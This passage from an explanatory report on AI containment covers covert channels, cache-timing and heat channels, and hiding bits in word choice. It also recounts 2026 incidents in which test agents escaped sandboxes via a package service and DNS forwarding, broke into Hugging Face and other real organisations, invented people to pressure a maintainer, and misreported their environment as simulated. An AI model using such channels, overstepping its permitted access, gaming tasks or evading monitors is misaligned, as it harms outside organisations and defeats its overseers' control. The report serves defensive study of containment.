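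Lampson pointed out that a program that gives wrong answers leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. Some of his examples of leaks are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the program's owner can read. A less obvious one uses file locks. Some systems won't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so a program can signal to another by opening or closing a file, without changing anything in it.

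Specialists now divide covert channels into two types:

- In a **storage channel**, one program changes something that another can read, directly or indirectly. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* gives the example of a shared disk. A program with access to secrets fills the last free space to send a 1, or leaves it free to send a 0. A program without that access then asks for space and learns the bit from whether the request succeeds.
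- In a **timing channel**, one program changes how long something takes for another. For example, it can send a 1 by keeping the processor busy and a 0 by staying idle, while the other program times its own work.

Storage and timing channels overlap. The position of a disk's reading arm is a kind of stored information, but another program detects it by timing its own next read. Lampson used "covert" more narrowly, for channels such as a program's effect on system load, and put storage in a separate category.

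Covert channels are hard to find because nothing has to malfunction. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. In the disk example, the system correctly reports that the disk is full. A proof that a kernel follows its specification won't reveal such a channel if the specification allows it, so the seL4 team needed a separate proof of noninterference.

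The security policy determines which paths count as covert. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that allows it in one direction. On the cluster, runs may send records to the log collector, so a hidden path in that direction adds little. A hidden path from the collector back to a run, or between two runs, would break the policy.

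Covert channels also threaten integrity. In Gligor's example, a payment program contains malicious code, and a user with no authority over payments secretly signals that code to print checks. Similarly, an agent might signal malicious code already inside the release pipeline, even though there is no permitted connection between them.

Looking for subtle channels makes little sense while an easy one is open, such as the package service described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

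Lampson considered a rule of *total isolation*, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. The rule would work, but he judged it impractical because even reading a file requires help from the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined program calls. He also proposed *masking*, in which the customer, rather than the program, decides what goes into any remaining channel.

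The cluster's operators could hide a run's finishing time from an observer by releasing all results at midnight. They could hide the length of a report by padding every report to the same size. Holding results until midnight can cause long delays, since the results of a run that finishes at 1 a.m. have to wait 23 hours.

### How much a slow channel can carry

Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A chapter of the Orange Book, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, suggests which rates to accept. Under the guideline, a channel above 100 bits per second is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. The guideline also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

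These thresholds are compromises because, according to the guideline, slowing a channel often slows legitimate work too, and some slow channels are so deeply embedded in a system's design that removing them would be very expensive.

The thresholds also ignore the size of the secret. The time a leak takes is

time = size of the secret in bits ÷ channel capacity in bits per second.

A terabyte of weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A 2,000-word description of a new training method contains about 96,000 bits as plain text.

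| Capacity | 1 terabyte of weights | 2,000-word description | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 10 microseconds | 26 nanoseconds |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 16 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 27 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 2.5 million years | 11 days | 43 minutes |

A rate limit therefore protects model weights very well, but not encryption keys, passwords or test answers. It only delays the leak of a short description of a discovery. To protect discoveries, RAND considers much more intrusive measures, including restrictions on employees' travel, remote work and communication.

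If a run must hold a key, giving the key a short lifetime can make a slow leak useless to an attacker. At 1 bit every 10 seconds, a key that expires after half an hour would be useless before its last bit leaked.

The weights are also less protected than the table suggests if an attacker has many channels or can shrink the file. A thousand channels of 100 bits per second each could carry a terabyte in about two and a half years. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually makes a model slightly worse, would cut that to less than eight months.

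For the weights, however, the permitted connection usually matters more than the covert ones. The earlier example allowed the cluster's serving machines to send out 200,000 bytes of text per second, which is 16,000 times the Orange Book's "high" rate of 100 bits per second. An engineer who wants to stop the theft of weights should reduce that figure before looking for covert channels. An engineer who needs to keep two runs apart should look for covert channels first, because the permitted connection between the runs carries nothing.

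Random noise slows a covert channel but rarely closes it. If the receiver misreads each signal with probability *p*, information theory gives the most that each signal can reliably carry:

C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

With 40 percent of signals misread, *C* is about 0.029 bits per signal. A program sending 100 signals per second could still pass on 2.9 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about a minute and a half. The capacity reaches zero only when *p* is exactly one half, because the received signals are then no more accurate than random guesses.

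### Agents on the same processor

In October 2026, OpenAI published the results of a test of its own containment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) recounts that agents in separate microVMs on the same host exchanged made-up secrets without a network connection or a shared writable file. They used a timing channel in the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The separation between the microVMs failed because they could still affect each other through the hardware they shared.

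The test is good evidence that current models can build such a channel, but not that they would do it on their own. OpenAI asked the agents to communicate and gave them source code and details of its systems. The agents also found channels in shared storage, in competition for processor time and in a cache that belonged to the offline web system. In most of the tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or supplied the code for using it. Most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit.

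The channel was already known. Tom's Hardware notes that researchers showed in 2017 that two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud could communicate through a cache fast enough to carry a remote login session. The covert channel could therefore do the job of a terminal, whose speed the Orange Book had used as its example of a dangerous rate. The new development was that agents did work that had previously required specialists.

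A cache channel like this needs a cooperating program at each end. Unlike the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which used related techniques, it can't by itself steal data from a program that isn't cooperating. This requirement offers little protection when the same model controls both agents, since each may have a reason to help the other. Network monitoring won't detect the exchange, because nothing crosses the network. Engadget reports that OpenAI responded by adding checks to its monitoring for models that try to collaborate.

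### Separate machines and time protection

The simplest defense is to put runs that must not communicate on separate machines. Two servers don't share a processor cache, though they may still share storage or a package mirror. Giving every run in the example cluster its own server would take a thousand servers. The operators could save money by letting runs share a server when communication between them would do little harm, such as several attempts at a practice task with no secret answer.

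If runs have to share a machine, the operators can give each one a fixed part of it. Gligor describes this defense for memory. Two programs can signal to each other by taking memory from a shared pool and giving it back, but that channel disappears if each has a fixed share. This wastes memory, because a busy program can't borrow what an idle one isn't using.

The seL4 researchers apply the same idea to time, in a design they call *time protection*. It works roughly like this:

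1. The system divides the shared cache. The address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the system gives each domain only memory that maps to its own part. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because otherwise the kernel's use of the cache could reveal what another domain had asked it to do.
2. Some parts of a processor core, such as its smallest caches, can't be divided this way. The system clears them whenever it switches from one domain to another.
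3. Clearing can take longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data, which would itself be a signal. The system therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

The researchers measured a slowdown of only about 2 percent on the experimental processor built with ETH Zürich, which has a special instruction for the clearing. The processor is a simple research design, so the figure may not hold for a large server.

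Dividing the cache also limits how many domains can share it. A 2-megabyte cache with 16 slots for each position, on a system that hands out memory in 4-kilobyte pages, has

2,097,152 ÷ (16 × 4,096) = 32

separate parts. At most 32 runs could each have one, and each would have only a thirty-second of the cache. Programs running at the same moment on different cores can still slow each other down by competing for the connection to memory, which most processors have no strict way to divide. A laboratory that is seriously worried about communication between runs would do better to use separate machines.

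Separate machines can still affect each other physically. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI described research in which two computers with no network connection communicated through heat. One computer heats up by running a heavy workload, and the other detects the change with its temperature sensors. Radio emissions can also carry signals, which is one reason for shielding a SCIF. A heat channel needs a cooperating program on a nearby computer and is extremely slow. At 8 bits an hour, for example, sending a 256-bit key would take 32 hours. Keeping the machines apart is usually a sufficient defense, so most laboratories should worry about shared services and processors first.

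### The person who reads the results

Somebody eventually reads the results, however strict the other controls are. That person can usually go home, use the internet and change systems that the agent can't reach. An agent could therefore get data out without a covert channel by persuading an engineer to add an address to the gateway's allowlist.

Lampson's list of leaks included the bill that a program's owner receives for its use. He thought suitable restrictions on the bill's form could reduce the information hidden in it to "a few bits or tens of bits". The same approach works for experiment results. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight possible causes of a failure carries at most three. If the operators choose the questions and permitted answers before the run starts, the agent has very little room to hide a message or make an argument.

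The agent can hide far more in a written report. If it can choose between two equally good words in 100 places, it can hide 100 bits, so three such reports could hold a 256-bit key. If the laboratory published the reports, an outsider who knew the code could recover the key. Having someone else rewrite the text in their own words would destroy most such messages, but it wouldn't protect the laboratory from a false claim that the rewriter believed.

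Some research needs the agent to explain something in free text, such as why a training run failed. The reader can then treat the explanation as a list of claims to check. If the agent recommends a command, an engineer should work out what the command does before running it anywhere with production privileges. If the agent recommends a change to the network rules, a second engineer could examine the logs and the proposed change before reading the agent's reasons for it.

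## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, AISI and others disclosed that agents in their tests had also acted against real organizations. OpenAI's agents had defeated working controls, but in most of the other cases the barrier was missing or allowed what the agent did.

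### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) stressed afterward that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The company had relied on its internal package service to supply software and do nothing else, although staff had seen evidence to the contrary more than six weeks before the break-in.

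| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes in the package service, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert on June 27 and let the run continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
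| July 8 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Responded to an alert, then linked the agents to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The trouble in May began with impossible tasks. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, so it probed the package service for a way out. Another left a note on the service, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and other agents started doing the same. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand in early July how significant these messages were.

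OpenAI came closest to stopping the agents on June 27. A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to pass messages and reach other machines. The monitoring had worked, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since been writing rules for which findings require escalation and what must happen next.

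The repair in early July left the service's outside connection in place. An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks, which they expected Hugging Face to host. They found user credentials already exposed on the internet and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a staging point. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

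Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came eleven and a half days after the first internet access and concerned different activity, inside the company's research systems. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

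The response on July 19 was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of a host machine. A faster shutdown would have prevented most of that day's damage.

Unsolvable tasks seem to have driven much of the behavior. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. These make up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Training also contributed, because OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for completing a task by an unintended route. The model behind most of the break-in had been in training while the earlier messages and internet route were available. A model can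 learn from a containment failure during training to look for similar openings, so the effects may continue after the failure is fixed.

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment, locked away the model family's weights and then rebuilt its defenses as described above. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it made that estimate in hindsight, judging the monitor on an incident it already understood.

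### The September lapse

The repairs after July dealt with the package service but left open another service that could carry information outside. On September 20, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent found that the cluster's name-lookup server forwarded requests to outside servers, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot.

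Monitoring caught the problem much sooner than in July, but the automatic shutdown failed and a person had to stop the run. The agent gained only limited internet access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defenses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1. Diario TI adds that OpenAI won't resume training the model involved in the lapse.

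### Test environments that were never isolated

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber tests for runs that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model broke into real systems belonging to three organizations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into practice machines to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber skills, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access and believed this was true, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

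Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic (2026) reports a total of four incidents in seven runs.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Unauthorized access |
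| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on a public software registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, until the model recognized that the target was real |

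The total of 141,006 runs includes every run that could have had internet access, whether or not it did. A laboratory therefore can't use the low rate of misbehavior, six runs in that total, to estimate how often a model would attack outsiders once it was online.

These incidents went unnoticed for much longer than OpenAI's. The earliest happened in January and was discovered in August. In a letter, members of Congress called it troubling that an April incident had gone undetected for about three months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began, and on July 27 it notified the three organizations it knew about at the time. The two it reached had not noticed anything either.

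Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as an operational failure because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it later decided that it had put too much weight on those statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped its attack in the original incident, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. A more accurate prompt might have helped, but these results are a strong reason not to depend on one.

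Irregular reported a very similar case involving OpenAI's models on July 29 (OpenAI, 2026). As in the earlier case, the models had been told that they were offline, the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the site through a basic weakness and used credentials it found there. Irregular paused the tests and has found no effect beyond the site's own data.

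Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment. Axios reports that Meta has said its models hacked real systems during testing, and Engadget names Google among the companies with reported incidents. When several laboratories use the same testing company, its mistakes can affect all of them.

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

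### Internet access that AISI allowed

In AISI's incident, the agents' task was to break into a simulated network, and AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and some systems they were not allowed to attack, but it gave no rules for using the internet. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

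AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. The runs weren't fully independent, so the figures don't measure how often each model would act this way on its own.

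In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring flagged it on July 28. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, some tasks were faulty. In several runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to treat going outside the permitted scope as the only way to succeed. Agents also went outside it in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI has since added network controls and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

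### Which mechanism would have stopped each failure?

The failures fall into three groups, according to what was wrong with the boundary.

| What went wrong | Case | False assumption | Time to detection | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation was never in force | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | The machines were offline | Up to about seven months | A connection check before the test |
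| Isolation was never in force | OpenAI's test at Irregular | The machines were offline | Not published | A connection check before the test |
| A shared service acted as a bridge | Hugging Face | The service could only supply packages | Eleven and a half days | A package service with no outside connection |
| A shared service acted as a bridge | September lapse | Name lookups went only to approved servers | Under 15 minutes | A lookup server that forwards nothing |
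| Agents used permitted access beyond its purpose | OpenAI's messages in May | Agents would use the shared credential only for packages | About two weeks | Separate, download-only credentials |
| Agents used permitted access beyond its purpose | AISI | Agents would use the internet only for their task | Up to three days | Tools copied in beforehand, or a download-only gateway |

The September case could also go in the first group, since a wrong setting caused it. But OpenAI had other barriers, and the lookup server provided a way around them, while Irregular's machines were simply online.

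The failures at Irregular would have been the easiest to prevent. Before each test, a program inside the environment could have tried to contact an outside address and blocked the test if it got through. Fictional companies could also have used web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real company can own one. These addresses would have prevented the confusion over names, but would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package.

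The Hugging Face break-in used a way out through the package service, so a stronger sandbox alone would not have prevented it. Removing the service's outside connection would have closed that route, whatever flaws the service had. Stopping the tests on June 27 and removing the connection before restarting them would also have prevented the break-in.

AISI's case is harder because the agents needed some of the access that they misused. GitHub is a normal place to get security tools, but the agent also tried to plant its code there, so an allowlist alone could not have permitted the downloads and blocked the planting. Copying the tools in beforehand is safer, but then the test no longer measures what an attacker with full internet access could do.

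A verified kernel, a hardware enclave or a guarded building would not have prevented any of these incidents. In every case, the agents used network connections or services that those mechanisms do not restrict.

Better instructions would have reduced the number of attempts. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its standard product setup, including its instructions to the model, could cut the rate at which models compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if one in ten of the thousand runs in the example cluster would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one attacker, and in July a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others.

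Whether a monitor catches an incident depends on what it examines. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, and those designed to block actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its environment was simulated. A network rule blocks a forbidden connection regardless of what the model writes.

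The table includes only cases with a published account. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The three groups are useful for checking a design, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell how common each kind of failure is.

### OpenAI's tests of its own boundary

After the September lapse, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to look for further weaknesses. The agents worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, with access to source code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

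The agents escaped from the virtual machines that separated them from their hosts. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the developers of the affected software and fixed them. The escapes go further than AISI's container tests, in which models exploited known kinds of weakness that researchers had planted. They are good evidence that current models can find a way out of a virtual machine when they have plenty of computing power and the source code, though an agent in an ordinary run would start with less information.

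The network results were also worrying, because the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the connected services that OpenAI had kept. The cluster needs these services and each has some connection to the outside, as was true of the package service in July. A vulnerability in one of them doesn't necessarily give an agent a usable route, because other network rules and monitors may still stop it.

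One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version at the time, so an operator who promptly installed every official update would still have had the flaw.

OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and chose which results to publish. It had reasons to report success, since it was explaining why it had restarted training. Its admission of widespread weaknesses is therefore more convincing than its assurance that it has fixed them.

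Outside reviewers have found problems too. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

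## How strong a guarantee can the layers give together?

After the failures of 2026, OpenAI and others put more barriers around their agents. An extra barrier helps only if it still holds when the others have failed, so engineers need to state which property each barrier guarantees, against which adversary, and under what assumptions.

### Five guarantees in the same form

| Mechanism | Property | Adversary | Main assumptions |
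|---|---|---|---|
| Verified kernel | A program can change only what its permissions allow | Any program on the machine | The hardware matches the model, the unverified code is correct, and the permissions are the intended ones |
| MicroVM | Code can reach the host only through a few virtual devices | Code that controls its own guest kernel | KVM, the processor and the device software have no flaw that the code can exploit |
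| Air gap | No data crosses a network link to the outside | Outsiders and programs that can act only over a network | Staff have found every link, and nobody adds one or carries harmful data across |
| Hardware enclave | The host can't read the protected memory or lie about which software it loaded | An administrator or hypervisor without physical access | The chip is sound, its signing keys are secret, and the approved software has no exploitable flaw |
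| SCIF | Unapproved people can't enter, overhear speech or pick up signals | Intruders and listeners outside | Approved staff are honest, guards respond in time, and someone secures the computers separately |

The verified kernel's guarantee holds against even the most capable program, but it covers only one machine. Of the five layers, only the air gap directly rules out the network connections that agents used against outsiders in 2026.

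According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI says that in its training system it must always be able to stop a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". This property is much clearer than "highly isolated", but "arbitrary" leaves room for dispute. The agent that questioned a public chatbot in September had only limited access, so someone could argue that the property still held. The property also doesn't cover messages between runs.

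Mechanisms can combine in two ways. One can supply an assumption that another needs. An enclave assumes that nobody attaches a device to the server's memory, and a SCIF's guards and locks help make that true. The enclave's guarantee is then in doubt if either part fails. If each fails 1 time in 100, independently, the chance of trouble is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 in 100. Alternatively, one mechanism can back up another, as when the cluster's network rules block an agent that has escaped its microVM. An attacker then has to defeat both, and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. A list of safeguards doesn't reveal which kind of combination it describes.

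A barrier also can't serve as a backup if the agent can ignore it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a March 2026 scale that divides a sandbox into seven parts, such as its network and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A part scores 1 if the program can ignore the rule, as it can with a proxy setting, 2 if software enforces the rule but an operator could change it, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if the limit is structural. These scores would help a buyer compare products, but they don't show whether the rule is right. For example, a strongly enforced rule still leaves a way out if it lets the package mirror contact the internet.

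### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a run in the example cluster can send data outside only by getting past its microVM, the network rules and a monitor that would stop it. Each layer fails in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 run in a million.

Now suppose one cause can disable all three layers, such as a stolen administrator credential, and that it does so in 1 run in 1,000. The total becomes

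0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about 1 run in 1,000. Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared cause. A fourth layer would barely help if the same credential controlled it, while halving the chance of the shared cause would almost halve the total.

A laboratory also has to consider the total risk across all its runs. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

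| Situation | Chance for one run | At least one failure in 10,000 runs | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% | 0.01 |
| Plus a shared cause that strikes each run separately | About 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| Plus a shared cause that strikes all the runs or none | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1.1% | 10 |

The last row could describe a wrong network setting that stays in place for a whole batch. A laboratory might complete hundreds of batches without trouble and then have 10,000 runs fail at once. The misconfigured machines at Irregular were closest to this case, because the same mistake put many runs online.

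A single layer can also contain several steps that all have to work. In OpenAI's September lapse, a person began looking at the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports confusion over whether to stop the run. If detection, decision and shutdown each work 99 times in 100, all three work only about 97 times in 100, so the layer fails about three times as often as the example assumed.

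Testing can't easily confirm a failure rate like 1 in a million. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher, a laboratory would need about 3 million runs without a failure, since 0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05. With a thousand agents running at a time and each run lasting an hour, this would take 125 days. The laboratory would have to start again after any significant change to the model, the sandbox or the network.

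### Why an adversary changes the figures

These calculations work best for random faults, such as disk failures. An agent trying to get out can look for the weakest layer and use what it learns from a failed attempt when it tries again.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article on the International AI Safety Report, reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50 percent of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7 percent chance, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The 50 percent figure comes from attacks on models' safeguards, not from sandbox escapes. But an agent in a sandbox can also try many commands in an hour, so a failure rate means little without the number of attempts.

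Help Net Security also reports that layered protections collapse when attackers target each filter in turn. An attacker with a 1 in 100 chance of passing each of three layers needs a million attempts on average if it has to pass all three in one attempt. If it can keep each success and continue from there, it needs an average of only 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total. OpenAI's agents could build on earlier successes in July because they shared discoveries through the package service. Single-use machines and barriers between runs therefore stop an attacker from saving its progress, as well as limiting damage.

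For a software flaw, an estimate of "1 in 100" may describe the engineers' uncertainty about whether the flaw exists. If it exists and the agent can find it, the agent may escape in almost every run. Engineers also need to revise the estimate for each new model, because a more capable one may find a flaw that its predecessors missed.

Using AI for defense can introduce another shared cause of failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If closely related models write the network rules, monitor the runs and serve as the agents under test, one blind spot could weaken several layers.

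Engineers can avoid some of these problems by counting the separate flaws an agent would need to exploit instead of multiplying percentages. An agent needs two flaws if it must get through both KVM and a network device managed from a different account. If a credential on the host also controls the network device, the KVM flaw may be enough. This count doesn't give a probability, but people can check it against the design.

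### Safety cases for training

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence justifies starting a run, and a safety case sets out the argument for that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to justify developing a system, including training it, as well as deploying it.

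On September 28, 2026, eight days after the September lapse, OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

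The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' main measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and AI agents check the training tasks so that the model isn't rewarded for cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only in tests would make the other evidence misleading. For containment, saved versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service that the model could reach in training. Write-once storage prevents changes to the records. For monitoring, an unanswered priority alert should pause the run automatically.

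Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out how a case gets approved:

1. The training team prepares the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the safety lead and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
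4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found software flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report is a valuable step because the people who want to train a model have a strong reason to believe their own case. But the reviewers all work for the company that the delay hurts. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing them would be a great improvement but didn't know whether it would be enough.

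The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. On November 18, OpenAI described how the layers it relies on change as a model moves from research to use. During training, the company can't yet be confident that the model is aligned, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack and internal systems, a sandbox prevents less, and the company depends more on alignment, system-level controls and monitoring. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

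OpenAI counts four layers of protection, but on this account they are not all at full strength at the same time. Multiplying four failure rates would therefore overstate the protection at each stage. Monitoring is important at every stage, so it could be a shared weakness. If a model learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, monitors could miss problems both in training and in use. The September guidelines are meant to prevent this by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that decide its rewards, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that looks good.

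### What evidence would support the claims?

A safety case for the example cluster would need separate evidence for each of its main claims.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No run can reach the internet | A full list of connections, a connection test before each batch, and attacks by the strongest available model | Security staff outside the research team |
| An agent that escapes its microVM still can't get out | Attacks that begin with control of the host | Outside security testers |
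| The monitor will notice an attempt | Staged attempts that the monitoring staff don't expect | Outside evaluators who can read the raw records |
| A flagged run will stop | Timed shutdown drills, including some with a service switched off | Auditors who can watch the drills |
| Training didn't reward escapes | Reward records and tests of saved versions of the model | Outside alignment researchers |

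OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. Its safety cases now include attacks by its own agents, which are given large amounts of computing power. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), these agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That is weaker than finding no route at all. The result supports containment and monitoring together, so a safety case shouldn't count it as separate evidence for each.

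OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying the July incident with its new safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Because OpenAI already knew about this incident, staged attempts of a new kind would be a better test.

OpenAI announced a shutdown system, Control Room, on November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job that runs an agent must be linked to an approved safety case and gets an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, the machine running the model checks that number with Control Room. The machine rejects the request if someone has stopped the job, and it rejects all requests if Control Room is unavailable.

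OpenAI's check resembles a reference monitor for model output. Researchers constantly change their own code, so OpenAI put the check in the much smaller set of programs that run the models. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the machines temporarily store earlier answers from Control Room.

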